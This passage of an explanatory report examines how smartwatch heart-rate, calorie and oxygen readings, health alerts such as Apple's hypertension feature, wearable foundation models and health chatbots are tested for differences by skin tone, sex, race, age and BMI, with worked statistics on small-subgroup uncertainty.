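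Results by BMI were similar. People with obesity had about the same absolute error as people with a BMI below 25, but a different mean bias and a lower intraclass correlation. The simulations showed a large loss of signal, but the error in heart rate was not correspondingly large.

| Fitzpatrick type | People | Mean absolute percentage error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 30 | 2.9% | 2.3% to 3.6% |
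| IV | 24 | 2.7% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| V | 4 | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.5% |

The error was larger for type V. After adjusting for BMI and repeated readings from the same person, the gap was 1.6 percentage points (p ≈ 0.05), or about 2 beats per minute at a heart rate of 130. But only four people had type V skin, and the interval in the table probably understates the uncertainty because Kostrna and colleagues calculated it from 11 combinations of person and watch, which are not independent. They call the result provisional. They recruited nobody with skin types I, II or VI, and signal loss would be most likely with type VI.

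Skin tone may matter more when the heart rate is changing. Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types*, found a difference only when people increased their effort again after an active rest. At that point the watch read relatively higher on darker skin, but most differences were under 5 beats per minute.

The bike tests may also be too easy. Mulholland and colleagues found that errors shrank slightly as heart rates rose, whereas Bent and colleagues found that walking increased the error on every device except the Apple Watch. Arm movement therefore seems to cause more error than effort does. Mulholland and colleagues mention two studies that found larger errors on darker skin during activities with more arm movement, although one didn't publish the supporting data and the other described the effect as negligible. Testing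 the same watches on runners with a wide range of measured skin colours would help settle the question.

### Calories

A watch's software estimates calories from heart rate, movement and the user's age, sex, height and weight, because no sensor in the watch measures them directly. The company keeps the formula secret. The reference method is indirect calorimetry, in which a person breathes through a mask that measures how much oxygen they use and how much carbon dioxide they produce. The body uses roughly one litre of oxygen for every 5 kilocalories it burns.

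Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) compared the four watches with this method in *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates*. The sample matches the one in their heart-rate article, so readers can compare the two sets of results. A positive bias means the watch's estimate was too high.

| Watch | Heart rate: mean absolute error (beats/min) | Calories: mean bias (kcal) | Calories: mean absolute error (kcal) | Calories: mean absolute percentage error |
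|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 2.5 | +22 | 34 | 36% |
| Garmin Forerunner 955 | 2.9 | +69 | 71 | 78% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | 3.4 | +57 | 58 | 66% |
| Fitbit Sense 2 | 3.9 | +3 | 31 | 32% |

The absolute errors come from the article's table. Its text gives 80 to 110 kcal, which doesn't agree with the other figures.

The Garmin watch had the second most accurate heart-rate reading and the least accurate calorie estimate, and the Fitbit had the reverse. Most of the calorie error must therefore come from the formula that converts heart rate into calories. The test conditions may have added to the error, because each watch stayed in cycling mode throughout, including five minutes of rest before the exercise and five after.

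The Fitbit's small bias is also misleading. Kostrna and colleagues discarded estimates that were 1 kcal or less, or more than 4.5 times the reference value. They had planned to remove outliers but set these limits only after seeing the data. Seven Fitbit estimates were above the upper limit, and including them raises the watch's mean bias from +3 to +129 kcal. Without a calorimeter, a buyer can't tell which readings to discard.

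#### Body fat, skin tone and sex

Calorie errors increased with body fat for all four brands. Kostrna and colleagues suggest that companies fit their formulas mainly to leaner people. Cycling may also have contributed, since the seat carries the rider's weight. A formula that assumes heavier people burn many more calories, as they do when walking, will overestimate their calories when they cycle.

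Skin type had no detectable effect on calorie errors (p = 0.89), but the study included only four people with type V skin and could easily have missed an effect. The result is still plausible, because an extra heart-rate error of 2 beats per minute would make little difference to calorie estimates that were already wrong by a third or more.

Kostrna and colleagues don't report calorie results by sex, although their study included enough women and men to compare and they entered each person's sex into every watch. This omission also makes their body fat result harder to interpret, because women have more body fat on average. A formula that worked badly for women could look like one that worked badly for people with more fat. The researchers also measured body fat with a handheld impedance device, and such devices usually use the person's sex to estimate body fat. Adding sex to the analysis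 could show whether body fat is still related to accuracy within each sex.

### How a pulse oximeter estimates oxygen

A pulse oximeter uses red and infrared light to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual wavelengths as about 660 nanometres for red and 940 nanometres for infrared. Haemoglobin absorbs more infrared light when it carries oxygen and more red light when it doesn't.

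For each colour, the device divides the ripple by the steady signal. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (red ripple ÷ steady red) ÷ (infrared ripple ÷ steady infrared)

The physics alone does not give an accurate saturation from R, because light scatters in living tissue. Manufacturers therefore use a calibration curve. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff draw blood from an artery and measure its saturation in a laboratory instrument called a CO-oximeter. The manufacturer then fits a curve through the pairs of R and measured saturation. A common textbook approximation is

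saturation = 110 − 25 × R

If the red ripple is 1.2% of the steady red signal and the infrared ripple is 2% of the steady infrared signal, R is 0.6 and the device displays 95%. If R were 0.56, it would display 96%.

Dividing each ripple by its steady signal only partly cancels out melanin's effect. The pigment dims both by the same proportion, but the lamps emit a small range of wavelengths and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones, which slightly changes the colour of the light that reaches the blood. A curve fitted mostly to people with light skin can therefore be wrong for people with dark skin. Mulholland and colleagues expect melanin to make oxygen readings too high. They suggest that heart-rate readings are not affected in this way because the software needs only the timing of the ripples, whereas an oximeter depends on their height.

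### Oxygen readings in hospitals

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, by Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020), drew wide attention to the problem. They used hospital records in which a patient had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. Among oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which usually reassure staff, they counted how often the blood test showed less than 88%, which is dangerously low.

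| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 other hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

In both sets of records, the oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. But the records listed race rather than skin colour, so they can't show how much of the gap was due to pigment. These percentages also don't apply to everyone who uses an oximeter, because doctors order arterial blood tests mainly for patients they are worried about.

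Mulholland and colleagues describe a small 2024 study in which Fawzy and colleagues measured the skin colour of intensive-care patients directly, as an individual typology angle. In patients with an angle below −30°, oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation by about 1 percentage point.

A 1-point shift in an oximeter's average error can greatly increase the number of large errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4.8% of readings will be at least 5 points too high when the mean bias is zero, and 9.1% will be when it is +1. A modest average difference between groups can therefore accompany a large difference in how often the device misses patients who need oxygen.

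Skin pigment is probably not the only cause of differences in oximeter performance. In 2022, a panel of outside experts told the FDA that oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin and that this increased their risk. The panel added that other factors, including poor blood flow at the sensor site, explained some of the difference.

### Oxygen readings on watches

The hospital results don't apply directly to watches. A fingertip oximeter usually shines light through the finger to a sensor on the other side. A watch measures light reflected from the wrist, where the pulse is weaker, and each company fits its own calibration curve. The racial gap could therefore be larger, smaller or absent on a watch.

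Few studies could detect differences by skin tone, sex or race. Of the 186 studies of consumer wearables that Schipper and colleagues reviewed, only 25 covered blood oxygen, with 2,053 participants in total. People with dark skin were rare in the studies that reported skin type. The reviewers had to estimate many of the percentages from published averages, and they think the true percentages of people with dark skin could be even lower.

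*Reliability and Safety of Smartwatch Blood Pressure and Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (2026) tested a Samsung watch on older adults and found no significant difference between women and men. The researchers report that skin tone caused no difficulties because the participants were racially homogeneous, but this also meant the study could not compare results across skin tones.

Correcting for skin colour may be feasible. Mulholland and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Guo and colleagues improved the oxygen readings of an experimental wrist device by including the typology angle in the calculation. A consumer watch would need to measure that angle or ask the user to match their skin to a chart.

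### The FDA's proposed test

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft guidance document that recommends a much larger calibration test than before. The 2013 guidance that it would replace recommended at least ten volunteers, of whom two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. The new draft recommends the following:

| Feature | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Participants | At least 150 healthy adults |
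| Skin-tone groups | Monk shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, with at least 25% of participants in each |
| Very dark skin | At least half of the 8–10 group with a typology angle of −50° or lower on the forehead |
| Sex | At least 40% men and 40% women in every skin-tone group |
| Readings | At least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial blood values, with 20 or more per person |
| Spread of readings | At least 30% of pairs from each skin-tone group, and at least 30% from each third of the range between 70% and 100% saturation |

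With 150 participants, the darkest group must have at least 38 people, including at least 16 women and 16 men. At least 19 people in the group, of either sex, must have very dark skin. If the group has only 38 people, each will need about 24 pairs of readings rather than 20 for the group to provide 30% of all pairs.

Without the typology-angle requirement, a company could fill the darkest group with people at the lighter end of that group. The FDA also recommends measuring skin tone where the sensor sits. It recommends recording race and ethnicity separately because it doesn't regard the Monk scale as a substitute for them.

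Separate results are necessary because the usual accuracy measure for oximeters, root mean square error, can conceal a gap. It is the square root of the average squared error. If an oximeter read 2 points too high for a quarter of participants and exactly right for everyone else, its overall root mean square error would be only 1 point. Under the draft, the company would also have to show that the device performs comparably across skin tones. According to Healio (2025), it could then state this on the label.

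The test uses healthy volunteers in a laboratory, who have good circulation, so it can't show what happens when dark skin and poor blood flow occur together, as they may in intensive care. The draft also recommends excluding people whose skin tone is uneven at the sensor or on the forehead.

Manufacturers and other commenters on the draft asked the FDA to justify the larger sample and to align its test with a new international standard then in development, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders*. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without major changes, and offers to review the new labels for such devices within 30 days.

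The FDA had still not finalized the guidance by October 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency put it on a second-tier list for the fiscal year that began that month, meaning it will publish the guidance if resources permit. The final version would only be a recommendation. The draft covers oximeters for medical purposes, including those sold without a prescription, but not oxygen readings for general wellness or sport.

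## How are health alerts, risk predictions and chatbots tested by subgroup?

Testers of a yes-or-no health alert need its sensitivity and specificity for each group, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a group gets more missed cases or more false alarms. Manufacturers rarely publish these rates. Apple published ratios between groups for its high blood pressure alert, but not each group's rates. Researchers test chatbots by changing only the patient's stated sex or race and checking whether the advice changes. Two such experiments from 2026 found no reliable difference, though neither could rule out every sizeable difference.

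### When the same alert is right more often in one group

The Apple Watch's hypertension alert analyzes the optical pulse signal over 30 days and warns users who may have high blood pressure. Apple (2025) found that it alerted 41.2% of people with hypertension and gave no alert to 92.3% of people without it. Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues applied these rates to a national survey of US adults with no known high blood pressure (University of Utah Health, *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability*, 2026). In that population, 36% of non-Hispanic Black adults and 24% of Hispanic adults had hypertension. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 people from each group.

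| | Black adults | Hispanic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 360 | 240 |
| Get a correct alert (41.2% of those with hypertension) | 148 | 99 |
| Get a false alert (7.7% of those without it) | 49 | 59 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 148 of 197 (75%) | 99 of 158 (63%) |
| Have hypertension but get no alert | 212 | 141 |
| Share of people without an alert who have hypertension | 212 of 803 (26%) | 141 of 842 (17%) |

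The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. If p is the share of the group with the condition, it equals

(sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Sensitivity and specificity are identical in both columns, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from p, the prevalence of hypertension. An alert is more likely to be correct for a Black user, but a Black user who gets no alert is also more likely to have hypertension. Bress attributes the difference in prevalence largely to social conditions.

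MedTech Dive reported that the alert's performance "varied by race and ethnicity", but the calculation couldn't have shown this because it assumed the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone. To find out whether the watch works less well for one group, a tester needs to compare its results across groups, separately for people with and without hypertension.

### What Apple published about its hypertension alert

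Apple did make those comparisons. It enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day with an arm cuff, and 1,863 of them provided enough data. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 45.3%) and gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 without it (95% confidence interval 90.6% to 93.7%).

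The FDA (2025) published Apple's subgroup results as ratios, which divide the first group's rate by the second's. A sensitivity ratio of 0.93 for women and men means women with hypertension were 7% less likely to get an alert than comparable men with hypertension. If the men's sensitivity were 42%, the women's would be 39%.

| Comparison | Sensitivity ratio (95% interval) | Specificity ratio (95% interval) |
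|---|---|---|
| Women ÷ men | 0.93 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.03) |
| All others ÷ White | 0.87 (0.69 to 1.10) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
| All others ÷ Black | 1.20 (0.93 to 1.54) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.00) |
| All others ÷ Asian | 1.42 (0.86 to 2.35) | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Hispanic ÷ all others | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.88) | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.06) |
| Skin types I–IV ÷ V–VI | 1.11 (0.84 to 1.47) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.02) |
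| Under 60 ÷ 60 and over | 0.69 (0.55 to 0.85) | 1.09 (1.04 to 1.15) |
| BMI up to 30 ÷ over 30 | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.81) | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) |

The alert's accuracy differed most clearly by age and BMI. It missed more cases in people who were younger or had a lower BMI, and gave more false alarms to people who were older or had a higher BMI. Cohen, Bress and colleagues did not account for this in their calculation. A sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 86% in people aged 60 and over would fit both the ratios and the overall results. With those values, about 75% of alerts in that age group would be correct, compared with the 81% they estimated.

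Apple concluded that comparisons of sex, race and skin tone suggested "no clinically meaningful difference". This conclusion didn't cover ethnicity, although the watch was 41% more likely to alert Hispanic people with hypertension than other people with hypertension. The confidence interval for this ratio excludes 1.0, which was Apple's test for a significant difference. One or two of the 16 ratios in the table could meet that test by chance, but Apple didn't discuss this result.

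Apple also described the results for Asian participants as "on par" with other participants' results. In the table, though, Asian people with hypertension were about 30% less likely than others to get an alert (1 ÷ 1.42 = 0.70). The interval ranges from slightly more likely to less than half as likely. The study had about 203 Asian participants. If hypertension was as common among them as in the whole sample, only about 64 had it, which is too few to show that the alert works equally well for them.

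#### What the adjustment leaves out

Apple adjusted the ratios for age, sex, BMI, race and blood pressure. On average, the Asian participants were younger than the others (43.0 against 50.9 years) and had a lower BMI (27.7 against 30.9). The alert misses more people who are young or slim, and adjustment removes the part of the gap that age and BMI explain. This helps an engineer check whether the watch reads otherwise similar people differently.

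Readers can't calculate how often the watch catches hypertension in Asian users at their actual ages and weights. Apple charted the unadjusted ratios beside the adjusted ones, but published neither the sensitivity nor the number of cases for any racial group.

#### Who dropped out of the analysis

Apple excluded 366 participants from the analysis because they had too little watch or blood pressure data or had seriously broken the study's rules. People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those enrolled but 12.2% of those analyzed, which means about 110 of 337 were excluded, or 33%, compared with 14% of everyone else. If the watch more often failed to get a usable signal through dark skin, the accuracy figures would not include those failures. These participants may instead have worn the watch less or skipped blood pressure readings, but Apple doesn't give the reasons for exclusion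 by group.

The table with these percentages contains at least one error. It lists 43.1% of those enrolled and 54.5% of those analyzed as female, which would mean that more women were analyzed (1,015) than enrolled (about 961). The 43.1% may be the men's share. The skin-type figures could contain a similar mistake, so the difference in dropout is uncertain, but it is a reason to ask Apple for the counts.

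### Sleep apnoea and irregular heart rhythm

Samsung's watch checks for signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. According to Innolitics' *Sleep Apnea Feature*, a consultancy's digest of the FDA file, Samsung compared the first version of the feature with overnight laboratory-style recordings in 620 people. The feature's sensitivity was 82.7% (76.7% to 87.6%) and its specificity was 87.7% (83.1% to 91.4%). The digest lists analyses by age, gender, BMI, skin tone and blood flow but doesn't give their results.

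The FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 in July 2026. Innolitics reports that the watch had a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 90.3% in a study of 475 people, and describes the results as consistent across gender, age, BMI and skin tone. Without each group's size and confidence interval, readers can't tell whether the rates were nearly equal or the groups were too small to show a difference.

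A subgroup result may depend on very few cases. Apple's irregular-rhythm alert looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. In a study of its second version, according to Innolitics, the alert flagged 124 of 140 people with the condition and did not flag 290 of 292 people without it. If 13% of the 140 were Black, roughly the Black share of the US population, the study would have included 18 Black people with atrial fibrillation, and missing one more of them would lower the alert's sensitivity for that group by over 5 percentage points.

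Innolitics reports that tests of future versions must meet minimum requirements for age, sex, race and skin tone based on US demographics.

### Predicting disease from weeks of watch data

Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, tested whether a week of ordinary watch and phone data can reveal a person's health. Most of the researchers worked at Apple. They built a foundation model, which learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled data and can then be used for many purposes. The data covered about 15 million weeks from 161,855 people in the Apple Heart and Movement Study. Participants were 62% male, 79% White, 5.7% Black and 2.2% American Indian, and could choose more than one race or ethnicity.

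The model takes hourly values of 27 measures, such as steps, resting heart rate and walking speed, and turns each week of data into a list of numbers. The researchers trained it to produce similar lists for two weeks from the same person and different lists for different people. They then fitted a simple formula to those lists for each of 57 tasks. Two were to predict age and sex, 47 concerned past illnesses and medicines, and eight concerned states that change over time, such as pregnancy, infection and sleep.

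The researchers compared this behavioural model with an earlier model of the raw optical pulse signal, a combination of the two, and a baseline. The baseline used each measure's average and variability, plus the person's age, sex and BMI for most tasks.

#### Heart failure

The table gives the combined model's AUROC for identifying people who had reported heart failure. Case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

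| Group | People | Cases | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16,370 | 155 | 0.884 (0.849–0.917) |
| Women | 10,102 | 93 | 0.879 (0.843–0.910) |
| Youngest third (up to 33) | 8,922 | 29 | 0.737 (0.639–0.830) |
| Middle third (34–46) | 9,264 | 58 | 0.842 (0.781–0.897) |
| Oldest third (about 47 and over) | 8,865 | 169 | 0.884 (0.857–0.911) |
| American Indian | 599 | 9 | 0.780 (0.586–0.941) |
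| Asian | 1,702 | 7 | 0.828 (0.653–0.982) |
| Black | 1,483 | 18 | 0.811 (0.683–0.919) |
| Hispanic | 2,886 | 23 | 0.900 (0.812–0.966) |
| Middle Eastern | 315 | 4 | 0.727 (0.405–0.906) |
| White | 21,749 | 222 | 0.873 (0.842–0.900) |

The scores for men and women are nearly the same. The racial differences could easily be due to chance, since the lowest score comes from four people with heart failure. The difference between the youngest and oldest people is better supported, because their intervals don't overlap.

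AUROC measures only ranking, so someone would have to choose a cut-off before the model could send alerts, and then measure sensitivity and specificity in each group. An AUROC of 0.88 could correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each. Under 1% of the men had heart failure, so at those values only about 4% of alerts to them would be correct.

#### Scores that come from recognizing age and sex

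The behavioural model predicted a person's sex almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), partly because Apple uses age and sex to calculate some of the 27 measures. A developer therefore can't remove information about sex from such a model just by leaving sex out of the inputs.

An overall score can be higher than the score in every subgroup. For heart failure, the behavioural model alone scored 0.858 across everyone but 0.618, 0.763 and 0.815 in the three age groups, from youngest to oldest. The overall test includes many comparisons between an older person with heart failure and a younger person without it, which a model can get right by recognizing age. Comparisons within an age group are harder, and they matter more to a 30-year-old who wants to know their own risk. Erturk and colleagues likewise suspect that the model uses demographic traits it has learned from the data.

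#### Thirty-six people and an impossible baseline

Another task was to recognize people who took calcium-channel blockers, drugs for high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Among 348 American Indian participants, the baseline scored 0.614 (0.523 to 0.701) and the behavioural model scored 0.825 (0.753 to 0.884). Both scores depend on only 36 people who took the drugs (10.34% of the group).

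The baseline's reported AUROC scores for this task can't all come from the same model tested on the same people. Its overall score was 0.793, but its scores for the racial groups ranged from 0.494 to 0.614, with 0.523 for White participants. In about 69% of the pairs that AUROC compares, both people were White. Even if the baseline ordered every other pair correctly, its overall score would be only 0.69 × 0.523 + 0.31, or about 0.67.

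Erturk and colleagues attribute the low subgroup scores to the baseline's use of demographic information, which helps less when people in a group are demographically similar. That is reasonable for the age groups, but race wasn't among the baseline's inputs, and White participants still differed in age, sex and BMI. The subgroup tables therefore can't show how much better the new model is than the baseline for American Indian people or any other group.

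#### Infection and pregnancy

Some gaps were larger for conditions that come and go. For respiratory infections, the combined model scored 0.776 for men and 0.727 for women, and 0.762 for White participants but 0.633 for Black participants. The intervals don't overlap in either comparison, but they may be too narrow because the samples count weeks, and several weeks from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

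For pregnancy, the optical model scored 0.879 for White participants and 0.532, close to guessing, for Black participants. The data for Black participants covered 9,897 weeks, of which about 49 (0.5%) were labeled as pregnant. Erturk and colleagues applied that label to the nine months before a birth and the month after it, about 43 weeks, so the 49 weeks could come from as few as two pregnancies. A developer should investigate a gap this large, but it may reflect two unusual women rather than a failure of the model for Black women generally.

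#### Google's larger model

Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, trained Google's SensorFM on over a trillion minutes of data from five million people. They tested it on 35 tasks with data from 13,985 others. Their main results pool all participants. They used demographic information as an input but did not break these results down by group.

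Adding demographic information improved SensorFM's predictions in 22 of 30 tasks. The largest version usually gained less than the smaller ones, which suggests that it had already learned some of these traits from the sensor data. SensorFM beat a model given only demographic information on 24 of the 30 tasks, so on the other six, facts such as age and sex were at least as useful as the watch data. Scores within each age and sex group would show how much the sensor data adds beyond those two traits.

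Narayanswamy and colleagues also gave SensorFM's predictions to a chatbot that writes health summaries. Four clinicians scored three versions of each person's summary on five criteria, which produced 1,860 ratings but covered only 31 people. Splitting 31 people by sex and race would leave a handful in most groups.

### Changing only the patient's sex or race

Chatbot users type their own questions, so researchers can test a chatbot by writing a description of a patient, changing only the stated sex or race, and comparing the answers. This method, called a swap test or counterfactual test, isn't possible with a watch.

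*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) swapped patients' gender using instructions to exchange pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", the online shorthand "28F" and "28M", and words such as "mother" and "father", while leaving all other medical content unchanged. Some cases can't be swapped this way, since describing a man as having an ovarian cyst would confuse the model. A changed answer can also be correct. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain, so researchers need to decide the right answer for each version before they call a difference an error.

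#### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the launch. Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients and agreed on how urgently each needed care. The researchers submitted each description in 16 versions, 960 in total. The versions covered every combination of four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the description included a remark that might mislead the chatbot (such as a friend saying it's nothing serious), and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

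The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients (17.0%) and 16 of 112 for white patients (14.3%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of sex either.

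The whole gap of three responses comes from one description. It presented a 23-year-old man or woman with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and included laboratory results. The chatbot failed to send the patient to an emergency department in four of eight responses for Black patients and one of eight for white patients. Across all the other descriptions, it made 15 such errors for each group. A test with many more emergencies could show whether the difference in that one case was due to chance.

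The chatbot's overall errors were much larger than this gap. It underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses about clear emergencies, and 28 of those 33 were about the same asthma attack. Equal results for Black and white patients can therefore mean that the chatbot is equally unsafe for both. These results apply to the version OpenAI offered in January 2026.

#### When the answer changes by itself

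Ramaswamy and colleagues submitted each version only once. But a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, so some answers will change after a swap even if the model ignores sex and race. A tester can measure this by repeating the unchanged question. If 9% of answers change on repetition and 10% change after a swap, the swap made little difference.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which one clinical AI system changed its action in 8.7% of such repetitions, and in 17.9% when the case called for caution with controlled drugs. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which a gender swap changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. Without the repetition rate for the same model and task, a reader can't tell how many of those changes were due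 to gender.

In a new experiment on pain treatment, Young and Matthews gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, six short cases and 50 more that clinicians had written. Each patient was a man or a woman of one of four races. Some cases stated this and others gave only a name, because models trained to be careful about race might react differently to an explicit label. They used two names per group so that the effect of one unusual name wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of race. They compared each patient with a White man in the same case, using the same random seed (a number that controls the model's random choices) for both.

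None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, about 69 would be expected to appear significant by chance. Differences in rated pain were within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, too small to matter. The opioid results were less certain, and the first part of the study, which used four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model had a far larger effect. The White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

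This is stronger evidence than the ChatGPT Health test that a patient's stated race has little effect on how current models rate pain. But the models filled in a fixed form as clinicians, rather than advising a worried person at home. Results also vary between tasks. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues that found effects of race and sex in general-purpose chatbots.

#### Comparing real groups

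A swap test shows whether the label changes the answer, but checking whether the system is right equally often for each group means comparing results for real people. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions for 721 girls and 784 boys. ChatGPT 4o was correct for 547 girls (75.9%, interval 72.6% to 78.8%) and 598 boys (76.3%, interval 73.2% to 79.1%).

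The girls and boys may have had different illnesses, and their families may have described symptoms differently. If accuracy had differed between the groups, the researchers would have needed further analysis to attribute the gap to the word "girl" or "boy". Equal accuracy doesn't prove the word had no effect either, because easier cases in one group could have hidden an effect.

A swap test avoids this problem by keeping the case the same, but it can miss a failure that the label doesn't cause. Suppose women with a certain heart problem more often report tiredness than chest pain, and a chatbot doesn't recognize tiredness as a warning sign. The chatbot would give the same wrong answer whether a description of tiredness said "woman" or "man", so the swap test would find no difference, although the chatbot would miss more women than men in real use. A developer needs both tests to find both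 kinds of failure.

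## What can be learned when a subgroup is small?

A test with a small subgroup can reveal a large error, but it can't show that a device works as well for that group as for others. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many. Researchers can borrow information from other groups, which makes most estimates more accurate but can hide an error that affects only one group.

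### How uncertain is a small group's result?

The standard error of an average is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average. For a mean bias, it is s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual errors and n is the number of people. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the sample average.

Limits of agreement are less certain than the mean difference because they also depend on the standard deviation, s, which is also an estimate. The standard error of a limit is approximately √(1 + 1.96² ÷ 2) × s ÷ √n, or 1.71 × s ÷ √n.

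Suppose a device's body fat errors have a standard deviation of 3.56 points. This is realistic, since Wong and colleagues found typical errors of 3.2 points for men and 3.8 for women with their body scanner.

| People in the group | Uncertainty of the mean bias (points) | Uncertainty of each limit of agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±1.7 | ±3.0 |
| 50 | ±1.0 | ±1.7 |
| 100 | ±0.7 | ±1.2 |
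| 400 | ±0.3 | ±0.6 |

With no mean bias, the limits of agreement would be about −7 and +7. But if the estimate came from 16 people, the true limits could be closer to ±4 or ±10. In very small groups, even this range understates the uncertainty, because a few people give a poor estimate of s. Statisticians therefore replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier when they calculate a confidence interval for the mean. The multiplier is 2.13 for 16 people and 4.30 for three.

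When a subgroup is small, recruiting more people from the majority makes the estimated difference between the two groups only slightly more precise. The standard error of that difference is √(s² ÷ n₁ + s² ÷ n₂), where s is the standard deviation within each group and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, so it depends mostly on the smaller group. If one group has 16 people, raising the other from 100 to 10,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.96 to 0.89 points.

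For an alert's sensitivity, n counts only the people who have the condition. If the alert catches a share p of them, the Wilson interval is

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

with z = 1.96. An alert that catches 18 of 20 cases has a sensitivity of 90% and an interval of about 70% to 97%. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), would give 77% to 103%, which is impossible. For 20 cases out of 20, it would give 100% to 100%, as if there were no doubt at all, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. If one person in ten has the condition, a company needs to recruit about 200 people from the group to find those 20 cases.

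#### Groups too small to show any disadvantage

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a group is too small to show a statistically significant disadvantage in yes-or-no decisions. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to show such a disadvantage. If the model refuses 50%, the group needs nine. If it refuses 90%, no group with fewer than 35 members can show a disadvantage, even if every member is refused. At that rate, 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is the usual cut-off for one side of a 5% test.

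The same reasoning applies to missed cases. Apple's hypertension alert missed 59% of people with hypertension. Showing that the alert works worse for a particular group would require at least seven people with hypertension in that group, even if the alert missed all of them.

Ferrara and colleagues use a different test for small groups because the standard formulas assume large samples. The test first treats every possible rate as equally plausible, then updates that assumption with the observed counts. Given that starting assumption, the resulting range has a 95% probability of containing the true difference. The test gives a usable range for a group of any size, but the range is still very wide for a tiny group.

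### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal accuracy

The three underweight men whom Wong and colleagues counted as showing no difference are an example. The body scanner overestimated their fat mass by an average of 2.97 kg, with a p-value of 0.155. (The article's conclusion states that 19 of the 24 subgroups had differences, apparently by mistake, since only five did.)

A reader can recover the confidence interval from these numbers. With three people, a p-value of 0.155 corresponds to an average 2.23 times its standard error, so the standard error is 2.97 ÷ 2.23, or 1.33 kg. Multiplying that by 4.30 gives a margin of error of 5.7 kg, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.7 to +8.7 kg. The underweight men in the study had about 8 kg of fat on average, so the data are compatible with anything from the scanner missing a third of their fat to it reporting more than twice the true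 amount.

An equivalence test, like the one Carrier and colleagues applied to the smartwatch, instead checks whether the whole 90% interval fits inside a window of acceptable error. The table uses a window of ±1.5 kg, which is about 2 percentage points of body fat for someone who weighs 75 kg. The intervals are calculated from the published averages and p-values.

| Group | People | Mean bias in fat mass (kg) | P-value | 90% interval (kg) | Significant difference? | Inside the window? |
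|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight men | 3 | +2.97 | 0.155 | −0.9 to +6.9 | No | No |
| Normal-weight men | 80 | +0.11 | 0.701 | −0.4 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| Asian women | 80 | +0.64 | 0.017 | +0.2 to +1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Underweight women | 24 | +1.23 | 0.014 | +0.4 to +2.0 | Yes | No |

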